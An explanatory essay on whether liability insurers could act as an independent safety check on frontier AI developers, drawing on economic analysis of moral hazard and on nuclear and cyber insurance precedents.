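# Insurers as an independent check on AI developers, and their reliance on what developers disclose

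## How insurance could check an AI developer

With liability insurance, a customer pays a regular premium, and the insurer pays the damages the customer owes to people it has harmed. Drivers, hospitals, factories and airlines buy it, and so do developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Because an insurer loses money when a customer causes harm, it has a reason to find out how careful each customer is, charge careless customers more, and refuse to cover some of them.

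Several legal scholars have proposed using insurance this way to restrain AI developers, especially frontier developers, the few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. A developer largely decides for itself how much to spend on testing and security. An insurer outside the developer's control, with a large sum at stake, would also judge those decisions. Deployers, the companies that use a developer's model in their own products or work, buy insurance too, so their insurers take on part of the same risk.

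### What a liability policy does

The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. The retention, usually called a deductible in household insurance, is the part of a loss the customer bears before the insurer pays anything. Suppose a company has a limit of $50 million above a retention of $5 million. If it owes $30 million in damages, it pays $5 million and the insurer pays $25 million. If it owes $200 million, the insurer pays $50 million and the company has to find the other $150 million or go bankrupt.

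The insurer also runs the lawsuit. Standard policies in the United States give it the right and the duty to defend its customer in court, and the power to settle. Abraham and Sharkey (2024), in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory*, estimate that liability insurance pays as much as 80 to 85 per cent of all damages in tort, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs such as negligence. They describe individuals and smaller businesses as close to figureheads in most suits against them. Large companies, which would include a frontier developer, keep more control and often defend routine suits themselves until they have used up the retention.

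### The insurer's levers

Before selling a policy, an insurer decides whether to cover the risk, at what price and on what conditions. Most of its influence begins with this process, called underwriting. Price is its mildest way to influence a customer. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the best-known case that insurers can do the work of safety regulators, and a condensed version for the Cato Institute compares premiums that vary with conduct to a tax on risk. The insurer sets how much each precaution lowers the premium, and the customer decides whether the precaution is worth its cost. Car insurers, for example, often take 20 per cent off the premium of an owner who installs an anti-theft transmitter.

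An insurer can go further and make a precaution a condition of cover. It can also carry out inspections, as pollution insurers do when they send engineers to landfills to see how the operator built them and disposes of waste. And it can refuse to sell a policy, which matters most where a company cannot do business without one.

Insurers can also influence customers through the terms of the contract. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) explains how retentions and limits leave the customer with something to lose, because the customer pays the first part of a loss and any part above the limit. Exclusions, which remove a kind of loss from the cover, have a similar effect. For example, most general liability policies exclude harm that the customer expected or intended.

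After a loss, the insurer can refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms of the policy. If the customer gave false answers when applying, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from its start. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that this saves the insurer a lot of work, because it can take most applications on trust and closely examine only those of customers who later make a claim.

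Insurers also give safety advice. Baker and Swedloff note that an insurer, unlike a consultant, pays for a covered loss whether its advice was good or bad. To recover a loss from a consultant, the client has to prove that the consultant was negligent and that the negligence caused the loss.

All this assumes that insurers want fewer losses. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps more money if fewer covered losses occur, and an insurer that can make its customers safer can undercut its rivals. But Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), argue that insurers can profit from a more dangerous world, because people buy more insurance when they face more danger. In their example, ransom payments by insurers finance further ransomware attacks, which increase demand for cover. Other scholars dispute that insurers raise risks on purpose.

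### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency of an insured party to take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. This worry is as old as liability insurance. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, writes that liability insurance would have seemed immoral at the start of the nineteenth century, and that the Soviet Union banned it.

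Adverse selection is a separate problem, which arises when the customers with the worst risks are the keenest to buy and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. For example, a careful developer with expected losses of $1 million a year may look the same from outside as a careless one with expected losses of $3 million. An insurer that charges both the average, $2 million, overcharges the careful developer and undercharges the careless one. If the careful developer leaves, the insurer collects $2 million a year against expected claims of $3 million. Both problems come from information asymmetry, which means that the insured knows more about its own risk than the insurer does.

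An example shows how much depends on what the insurer can observe. A developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard costing $400,000 a year would halve that chance. An uninsured developer that would have to pay the whole loss buys the safeguard, because it cuts expected losses by $500,000 a year, leaving the developer $100,000 better off.

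If the developer instead has full cover at a flat premium of $1 million, the safeguard still costs it $400,000, but the saving goes to the insurer, so the developer does not buy it. If the insurer offers to cut the premium by $500,000 for developers that have the safeguard, the developer buys it again. The offer only makes sense if the insurer can verify that the safeguard exists and works, because otherwise every developer will say it has one. Verification must also cost less than $100,000 a year, since that is all the safeguard saves beyond its own cost.

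In Shavell's general analysis, when insurers can observe care and price it, customers buy full cover and take every precaution that is worth its cost. When insurers cannot, partial cover may restore some of the incentive to take care. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. A customer who insures only $60,000 of the liability must cover the other $40,000, so the precaution saves that customer $1,200 on average, more than it costs.

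This remedy is weaker for rare and very large losses. In the AI example, halving the 1 per cent chance of a $100 million loss would be worth $400,000 to the developer only if it had to bear $80 million of the loss itself, which would leave it with hardly any insurance.

An insurer that cannot observe precautions in advance can check them after a loss instead. As Shavell notes, it can write a policy that pays only if the customer had taken them. A developer that lacked the safeguard would then bear the whole $100 million, so it has the same reason to buy the safeguard as it would without insurance. This works if investigators can establish afterwards what was in place, and if the developer has enough money for the threat to matter. When the insurer doesn't pay, the victims may also be left with nobody able to compensate them.

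### Do insurers reduce harm overall?

In the example, the insurer that verifies the safeguard has only returned the developer to where it stood without insurance. Sceptics think this is usually the case. In 2022, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz used the name "regulation thesis" for the claim that insurers act as private regulators, and argued that its supporters expect too much. In their view, a retention is better understood as the absence of insurance than as a tool of control. On this argument, most of what insurers do about risk offsets harm that the insurance itself caused.

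Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a way to settle the matter case by case. The measure is the "net regulatory effect": the harm that the insurer's efforts prevent, minus the harm that moral hazard adds. Where the result is negative, Trout speaks of a net hazard effect. (Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.)

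Under the flat premium in the example, the developer drops a safeguard it would otherwise have bought, so the net hazard effect is an extra $500,000 a year in expected harm. The verified discount has a net effect of zero. Insurance can reduce expected harm below the uninsured level only if something was already wrong before the developer was insured.

The developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it may owe and so less deterred by them. Suppose it has only $60 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth $300,000 a year to it, and it declines to pay the $400,000 a year that the safeguard costs. If an insurer covered the full $100 million and verified the safeguard, the developer would pay for it, preventing $500,000 of expected harm a year that liability law alone had failed to prevent. But the developer would not choose to buy this policy, because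 the premium and the safeguard together cost $900,000 a year, and it expects to lose only $600,000 a year uninsured. This is one reason Trout and others want to make such cover compulsory.

Trout finds other distortions in the frontier AI industry. Developers are racing for market share, and each bears the full cost of its safety research while rivals share the benefit. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and the company that moves fastest may well be the one that has most underestimated the danger. If Trout is right, insurers have a good deal to correct, though this does not establish that they will.

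The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites studies in which insurance appears to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, and others in which cover for small, frequent pollution had little effect or made matters worse. In one American study, drivers who accepted monitoring in exchange for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30 per cent safer. Trout also credits insurers with a 50 per cent fall in workplace injury rates in the United States between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly liable. Technology improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers.

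Insurance for company directors is a discouraging case. It covers the directors and officers of listed companies against suits by shareholders. Baker and Swedloff report that insurers make little use of their power to influence the companies they cover. They give no discounts for particular precautions and do not make cover depend on any. Earlier research by Baker and Sean Griffith, which Baker and Swedloff cite, offers the explanation that executives buy these policies with shareholders' money and do not want an insurer interfering in how they run the company. One insurer sent a customer detailed recommendations for avoiding losses, and the customer sent them back, not wanting them in its files.

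Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect the sceptics to be right about AI. Many AI incidents never become public, so insurers will lack data on how often they happen. There is also little agreement on which safeguards work. An insurer that cannot measure a safeguard cannot charge less for using it, so the premium stays flat, as in the example. Schwarcz and Wolff draw largely on cyber insurance, where many insurers have set premiums by a company's revenue or industry.

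Trout replies that AI systems are unusually easy to test, since an insurer can pay people to attack a running model, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. Trout adds that even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a developer's business would restrain that business somewhat. That seems right, but such a premium would not give the developer a reason to buy any particular safeguard. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are confident that insurers will cover AI liability, and predict that worries about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right, but the cover might still not make anyone safer.

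### Fewer lawsuits or less harm

A liability insurer pays for harm only when its customer owes damages. It can therefore save money by making harm rarer or by making it harder for victims to win claims.

In the AI example, suppose that for $200,000 a year lawyers could arrange the developer's affairs so that victims won half as often. This would cut the insurer's expected payments by $500,000, as much as the safeguard would, at half the cost. An insurer that considered only its accounts would therefore prefer the lawyers to the safeguard, even though the chance of the accident would remain 1 per cent.

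Trout calls this the most severe way in which regulation by insurance can fail, and says it has happened in employment insurance, where research found insurers coaching employers mainly in how to avoid being sued. Something similar happens after cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers lead the response to a breach partly because they can supposedly keep the findings confidential. According to Trout, the lawyers whom insurers supply sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing findings with the attacked company, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. The insurer loses too, because, as Schwarcz and Wolff observe, its claims records often do not show which safeguards were in place.

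How far an insurer goes in this direction depends on the law. Where victims must prove negligence, records of what the company knew can be used against it, so it gains by hiding them. Under strict or no-fault liability, the company owes damages whether or not it was careless, so it gains less by hiding records and more by preventing accidents. Duties to disclose also help. Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about most of this, but all three welcome the 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to report their safeguards.

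### Why an insurer's check might fail separately

A frontier developer already tests its models before release, guards them against theft and monitors their use. But the same executives set the budget for all of these safeguards, under the same deadlines and with the same beliefs about what the model can do. If those beliefs are wrong, or a rival is about to release something better, several safeguards may weaken at once. An insurer has different owners and competitors, and must by law hold capital against large losses, so the pressures that lead a developer to cut corners won't necessarily lead its insurer to allow it.

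In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) contrasts insurers with auditors. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, and loses little directly if its assessment is wrong, whereas an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. Weil cites the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing body founded in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

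The developer also picks and pays its insurer, which somewhat limits the insurer's independence. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to press insurers for quick, unintrusive assessments by threatening to go to a competitor. A captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, has almost no independence. A mutual, which its policyholders own jointly, is in between. Trout favours one for AI developers because no single member would control its board.

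An insurer's independence also depends on where it gets its information. Suppose a developer's tests miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten, and the insurer's separate tests do too. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the flaw one time in a hundred. If the insurer only reads the developer's test report, it will miss the flaw whenever the developer does, so the chance that both miss it stays at one in ten.

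How effectively an insurer can check a company therefore depends on whether the insurer can assess the risk for itself, whether it can make the company act, and how much of the loss the insurer bears.

To see the risk, an insurer needs evidence that the developer did not select, such as results from the insurer's own inspections or from tests by specialists it hires. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, count the opacity of AI systems among the severe obstacles to this. Questionnaires and published safety reports are better than nothing, but they leave the insurer dependent on how candid the developer is and how well it understands its own models.

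An insurer can make a developer act only if the developer needs the policy and cannot get one elsewhere on easier terms. A developer rich enough to go without insurance can ignore the insurer's demands, and one with several offers can choose the least demanding.

Whether an insurer makes the effort to check a developer depends on how much the insurer stands to lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. But the incentive weakens for the largest risks. Weil concedes that an insurer is itself judgment-proof for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and that it has no more at stake in such risks than a paid auditor. Weil responds that tighter security, containment and monitoring reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses, so an insurer that prices the ordinary losses well also helps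 reduce the catastrophic ones.

A small policy gives the insurer little to bargain with, even when it has full information about the developer. Suppose the developer with $60 million of its own buys a policy that pays only the first $10 million of the $100 million loss. The safeguard saves the insurer $50,000 a year, so the insurer can lower the premium by at most that amount. The safeguard also saves the developer $300,000 a year in expected losses that it would bear itself. The total saving of $350,000 is less than the safeguard's $400,000 cost, so the developer does not buy the safeguard.

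## Nuclear power: insurers that inspect the plants they cover

American nuclear power is the strongest precedent for an insurer that acts as a safety check. The insurers employ engineers who visit the plants, owners must buy cover to hold a licence, and a bad accident would cost the insurers hundreds of millions of dollars. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) presents the arrangement as a model for frontier AI. However, it is hard to establish how much safer the insurers have made the plants.

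Two organisations provide most of the cover. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies, pays people outside a plant for the injuries and damage an accident causes. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies, pays for damage to the plant itself.

### The pool and its engineers

Insurers formed the pool in 1956 so that each would bear only a share of the losses from any accident. It first offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had ever had more than $15 million available. These figures come from *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

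ANI's underwriters rely mainly on judgement to set premiums because they have hardly any past accidents to learn from, whereas a car insurer can use crash records. They consider a reactor's type, size, containment and operating history, and how many people and how much property are nearby. Size and location usually affect the premium most, and an owner can do little about either once the plant is running.

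After inspecting a site, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) uses its engineers' findings to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which according to Trout can add a surcharge to the basic premium. ANI engineer Seth Breitmaier says in *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW, that inspectors examine how the plant monitors groundwater and radioactive releases, guards against fire, handles and ships waste, limits workers' radiation doses and would respond to an emergency. They also recommend ways to make losses rarer or smaller, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*.

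The insurers inspect the plants but also rely on what the owner tells them. Under the standard policy, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Energy Liability Policy (Facility Form)* (2022), they accept the risk "in reliance upon the statements in the declarations".

Breitmaier says the inspections are meant to make claims less likely and to make sure ANI can defend against them. The second aim matters little after a severe accident, because ANI's policy then waives most of the usual legal defences and in effect accepts strict liability. ANI therefore has to rely on preventing such accidents.

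The surcharge is unlikely to worry an operator much. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million a year, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an estimate by an executive at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, interviewed in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Even if ANI doubled the premium, the increase would cost the owner about a ninth as much as one such shutdown.

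ANI also puts about 75 per cent of each premium into a reserve fund and returns part of it after ten years. The refund depends on losses across the whole industry, so it hardly rewards an owner for running its plant better than others do.

ANI influences plants mainly through its power to refuse a policy. Owners of large reactors must carry liability cover, and no other pool sells it. Breitmaier says ANI does not approve new policies automatically, and that reviewing a site with old contamination can take months. But ANI seems to expect to issue a policy in most cases. It sometimes does so before a plant has finished developing its safety programmes, and then follows their progress for years. Breitmaier says that ANI, which has a small staff, never wants to be the reason a project is late.

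### Price-Anderson, layer by layer

Power companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act caps what the industry can owe for an accident and arranges most of the money in advance. At first private insurers provided $60 million and the government promised another $500 million. After Congress amended the Act in 1975, payments by reactor owners gradually replaced the government's share. By November 1982 there were enough large reactors that the government's promise to them lapsed.

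The NRC and the Congressional Research Service (2025) give the current amounts:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | ANI's members and their reinsurers | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge, if that is not enough | The same owners | Up to 5 per cent more, about $750 million in all |
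| Anything further | Nobody automatically; Congress decides whether to give relief | No fixed amount |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on liability. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. ANI pays the first $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion is split equally among the 95 reactors, at $100 million each. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner. Owners can spread the payments over several years. In 2020 the most an owner could be charged in a year was about $20.5 million per reactor.

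Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) objects that the cap and the pooling leave an owner with no reason to consider the financial cost of dangers specific to its own plant. The objection is fair for harm to the public but goes too far overall, because an owner can also lose the plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst at an American nuclear plant, the liability insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the site cleanup cost about $973 million.

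ANI's own stake is about 3 per cent of the capped total. Once damage passes $500 million, a worse accident costs ANI almost nothing extra. It may have to advance up to $30 million if some owners fail to pay their share, which it can reclaim later. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, about 400 times ANI's limit. The limit has not grown in real terms since 1957, when it was $60 million, or more than $500 million in 2019 money.

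ANI's members keep more of the risk than they used to. They passed 69 per cent of the liability to reinsurers in 1998, but only 34 per cent by 2019. Trout takes this as a sign of growing confidence in their underwriting. It also means the companies paying for the inspections have more to lose if the inspectors miss something.

### The mutual and the industry's inspectors

NEIL has a larger sum at stake, because a single disaster could cost it well over $1 billion. The NRC makes owners carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each reactor site to stabilise and decontaminate the reactor after an accident, and NEIL is the only company that provides it. NEIL also reinsures ANI, and in 2019 it had taken on 27 per cent of the pool's liability cover.

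Like ANI, NEIL uses nuclear engineers, both employees and contractors, to help prevent losses. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member up to ten times that member's annual premium, though according to InsuranceNewsNet it has never done so. PropertyCasualty360 (2006) put NEIL's premiums at more than $250 million a year, so a full charge at that time would have raised at least $2.5 billion. Each member would probably have been paying for an accident at another member's plant.

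This gives the power companies a reason to want each other's plants inspected, and INPO does much of the inspecting. The companies founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. It monitors operating data from every American nuclear plant, sends teams to visit the plants, and shares the best practices those teams find. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

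NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, according to Trout, who relies on research by John Gudgel. An owner therefore has little choice about joining INPO if it has to buy insurance that only NEIL sells, although membership is legally voluntary, as Camacho says. Camacho also reports that INPO's practices are a key reference for insurers when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

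INPO has occasionally used its influence forcefully. Trout recounts a case from Joseph Rees's study of the industry after Three Mile Island. A power company had ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

People who want AI developers to form a mutual often take NEIL as their model. Trout writes that scholars dispute the safety role of mutuals less than that of other insurers, and cites Abraham and Schwarcz, two of the main sceptics, on this point. There are good reasons to expect a mutual to do better, since its owners keep the savings from fewer accidents. A commercial insurer that pays for safety research may also benefit its competitors, and it may lose customers if it is too strict.

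Nuclear insurance is a poor test of this, however. ANI belongs to commercial insurers and NEIL to its customers, but they cover the same plants, and NEIL carries part of ANI's risk. ANI also has no competitors, so it can advise its customers and share what it learns without losing business, and this lack of competition may matter more than who owns it.

### Three Mile Island and the insurers' record

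On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. ANI was already insuring plants against liability, with $140 million of cover available for the accident. Its cover had not prevented the accident, but it handled the aftermath well. Its adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and the pool reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

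Much of what now looks impressive came after the accident. The industry founded INPO that same year and NEIL in 1980, and the NRC then began to require insurance for cleaning up a site. But an earlier mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited, was probably operating before the accident. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020) records that it merged into NEIL in 1997. NEIL's chief executive retired in 2006 after 33 years with the insurer, which implies a start in 1973, before NEIL was founded. If Nuclear Mutual was already operating, a mutual without INPO was not enough to prevent the accident either.

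The insurers apparently judged the general level of danger better than the government did. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from the insurers' premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* compared both sets of estimates with the evidence from that accident and also found the insurers' more accurate.

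Some of this may be luck. Insurers usually charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so a high premium need not mean they had seen something the government missed. Even with an accurate estimate for the whole industry, they would not have known which plant was about to fail.

There is some evidence that ANI can tell safer plants from riskier ones. According to Trout, Gudgel found that ANI's Engineering Rating Factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index that INPO normally keeps private. But ANI reviews the work of both organisations, and its premiums take a plant's regulatory record into account, so some correlation would appear even if ANI's engineers found nothing new. If all three rely on the same information, they may also miss the same problems.

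Gudgel's wider research also has difficulty separating the effect of insurance from other causes of safety. Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), compares nuclear power with environmental pollution and cybersecurity in health care, and concludes that insurance can make companies safer. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants*, relates liability and property premiums to measures of nuclear safety. Such a relationship could mean that insurers made owners more careful, or that owners became more careful for other reasons and insurers adjusted their premiums in response. Every large American reactor has to carry this insurance, so there is no uninsured group to compare them with.

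In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits the industry's self-regulation with transforming safety after 1979. His account can explain how INPO got companies to comply, but it does not separate the effects of the insurers, INPO and the government. The NRC can order a plant to close, and it was one of the two bodies INPO told when it wanted the company that had ignored it to act.

The next few years may provide a better test. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that Nieh justifies this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If the plants stay as safe with fewer federal inspections, the case for INPO and the insurers will be stronger.

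### What frontier AI developers share with reactor owners

ANI's small staff can know its customers well because it has so few. In 2020 the United States had 94 working reactors at 56 sites. Even fewer companies train frontier AI models, so a small team of specialists could get to know them all. But insurers would collect few premiums to set against a catastrophe. Nuclear insurers had the same problem and formed a pool to deal with it.

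A reactor also stays in one place and changes slowly, so an engineer who returns after a year will find much the same machine. An AI developer has offices and data centres that an inspector could visit, but it may replace its best model within months, and its customers use each model in ways the developer never tried. Insurers would therefore have to repeat their tests constantly. Trout points out that software is easier to attack in a test than a reactor is, which partly offsets this difficulty.

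Insurers would find it harder to get the same access to AI developers. ANI's engineers can inspect a plant because its owner needs ANI's policy and cannot get one with looser conditions elsewhere. AI developers can release a model without insurance, which is partly why some proposals for compulsory AI cover are modeled on Price-Anderson.

Nuclear companies also share a reputation. Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, said they had learned from Three Mile Island that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (quoted in NEI Insight, 1999). AI developers may be in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all.

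But a shared reputation does not always make companies cooperate, even in the nuclear industry. By April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully. These start-ups probably resemble AI developers more than the power companies of 1979 did. Most of those power companies were regional monopolies and lost no customers by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete directly. AI developers also stand to lose less money from one another's mistakes. The owner of a large reactor may have to pay $158 million for an accident at someone else's plant, while an AI developer owes nothing when a rival's model causes harm.

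## Cyber insurance: security questionnaires and what they changed

Nuclear insurers send engineers to a few dozen sites. Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking and other computer failures, have far more customers and judge them mostly by questionnaire. Sceptics of AI insurance rely heavily on this precedent because they expect AI insurers to do the same. The evidence on cyber insurance is also better than the evidence on nuclear insurance, because researchers can compare companies that buy cyber insurance with companies that don't.

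### How the questionnaire became the standard check

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal information had been stolen. Many of those people sued, and insurers began to cover the legal costs (Schwarcz and Wolff, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025), which averaged $1.07 million per breached company in a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute. Insurers later covered other losses too, including those from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Worldwide cyber insurance premiums rose from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body.

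The American government hoped that cyber insurance would make computers safer. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security called experts together to discuss how to help the market grow. Officials expected companies to improve their security to get insured, just as building owners install sprinklers to get fire insurance. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts for them. They could also update their terms every year, much faster than a government could change a regulation.

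In practice, insurers relied on questionnaires. A typical one has dozens of questions, such as whether the company encrypts its data, installs security updates regularly and has a plan for responding to an attack. Most also cover multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password plus another proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

An honest "yes" can still mislead the insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff give the examples of a company that encrypts its data badly, and of one that uses MFA but forgets to switch it on for some old accounts. An attacker may need only one such account. (Some answers are simply false, and the insurer Travelers took one customer, International Control Services, to court over its answers about MFA.)

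*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a study by the large insurance broker Marsh McLennan, suggests that an insurer can learn little from a single answer. The broker matched companies' answers to its own questionnaire with a year of their cyber incidents. Companies without MFA for remote logins were 1.25 times as likely to have an incident as those with it. On two other questions, about administrators' accounts and the most sensitive data, the companies that answered "yes" had slightly more incidents. The benefit was clearest among companies that answered "yes" to all three questions, as companies without these protections were 1.44 times as likely to have an incident.

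### Why premiums followed revenue and sector

Insurers learn so little from questionnaires that they base most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, Schwarcz and Wolff report. Revenue and industry are reasonable guides to how much an attack might cost, and may be enough to keep an insurer solvent. But premiums based on them don't reward a company for better security.

Insurers also had security scores from specialist firms, based on scans of the systems a company exposes to the internet for known flaws and signs of infection. These scores are imperfect, but they help predict incidents. They include little about what happens inside the company, such as how it monitors its own network.

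In Pain and Romanosky's report, Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen summarises a study of cyber insurance contracts sold through one of the largest American brokers between 2019 and 2022. Companies' own survey answers helped predict which applicants got cover, while outside scores of their security did not. The scores also made no meaningful difference to premiums. Insurers controlled their losses mainly by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

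Ning suggests reasons for ignoring the scores. Often only large insurers have access to them, and the firms that produce them sometimes revise them after an incident, which makes the scores less useful for predicting the next one. Still, low coverage limits protect an insurer without making its customers any safer.

### What ransomware changed

In 2019 and 2020 insurers received an unexpected wave of ransomware claims. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Some organisations found it almost impossible to buy cover. In January 2022 Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift* reported that premiums were rising while policies covered less.

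Insurers also became stricter about security. The broker Marsh McLennan listed 12 controls, including MFA, tested backups, staff training and software that monitors computers for intrusions, and now describes them as a minimum requirement. A company that lacked any of them was more likely to be refused cover. The insurer Allianz, for example, rejected an airport that had no MFA for remote access, managed its backups badly and did too little to check its suppliers.

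As in nuclear insurance, insurers' power to refuse a policy seems to have influenced customers more than small changes in price. Refusal probably worked because most insurers were losing money on the same kind of claim and tightened their terms together. A company that one insurer turned away could not easily find another with lower standards.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Surveys offer some support. In a 2024 Sophos survey, 76 per cent of companies said they had spent more on security to apply for cyber insurance. Another, by Delinea, found that about 96 per cent had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both Sophos and Delinea sell security products, so they have an interest in these results.

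Companies also had other reasons to improve their security. Ransomware was a threat whether or not they were insured, and Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that regulators took a more active role after an attack on a major American oil pipeline. Insurers very likely sped up the adoption of multi-factor authentication (MFA), but nobody has measured by how much.

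A minimum requirement gives a company a reason to meet it but not to exceed it, and a questionnaire is often still the only check that the company has met it. Prices have since fallen again, according to Pain and Romanosky. If insurers compete harder for customers, they may find it difficult to keep their requirements strict.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance helps companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability, but does little to prevent attacks. They expect the same of AI insurance. The evidence is stronger for some of their five main premises than for others.

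Insurers lacked data on cyber incidents. Companies had to report thefts of personal information, but they could keep most other incidents secret, and usually did to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, so old records soon became a poor guide to future attacks. Congress did not pass a broad incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

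This premise is weaker now that insurers have large claims records. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* describes data from the insurer At-Bay covering more than 100,000 policy years (one policy year is one policy in force for one year). In 2025 attackers got in through remote access services in 87 per cent of ransomware claims. Where At-Bay could identify the entry point, virtual private networks, which let staff connect from outside the office, accounted for 73 per cent, up from 38 per cent in 2023. An insurer with this data can tell its customers where to look for weaknesses. But such a large change in two years supports Schwarcz and Wolff's point that the data goes out of date quickly.

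The second premise is that insurers are bad at assessing security. Some now go well beyond questionnaires, hiring testers to try to break into a customer's systems or scanning for new flaws during the policy. The insurer Coalition runs decoy computers to learn what attackers are doing, and warns customers about flaws that attackers have begun to exploit. Some Google Cloud customers can send insurers up-to-date reports of their security settings. Even so, Sezaneh Seymour and Daniel Woods of Coalition write in Pain and Romanosky's report that most insurers still use questionnaires, uploaded documents or outside scans. Woods has also written papers with Schwarcz and Wolff, so the sceptics and at least one insurer agree on this point.

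Third, insurers do not know which controls work best. Most used to name MFA, intrusion-detection software and limits on administrators' privileges as the three most important. When Marsh McLennan compared controls with claims, hardening (replacing weak default settings with secure ones and enforcing them across the company) came first by a wide margin. This suggests that insurers had been emphasising the wrong controls, but also that they can learn from claims.

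An insurer that wants to test an applicant's systems may lose the sale to a competitor that only sends a form. Insurers seem to be moving toward even lighter checks on smaller companies. In 2024 the broker Howden launched a platform that can quote for businesses with revenues of up to $250 million using only four pieces of information. This may help more small companies buy cover, but an insurer can't learn much about their security from four answers.

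*Lessons Lost* (2023), by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, found that lawyers directing the response to an attack often advise investigators against writing formal reports and restrict access to any documents the investigators produce. The researchers interviewed 69 experts and held a workshop to check their conclusions.

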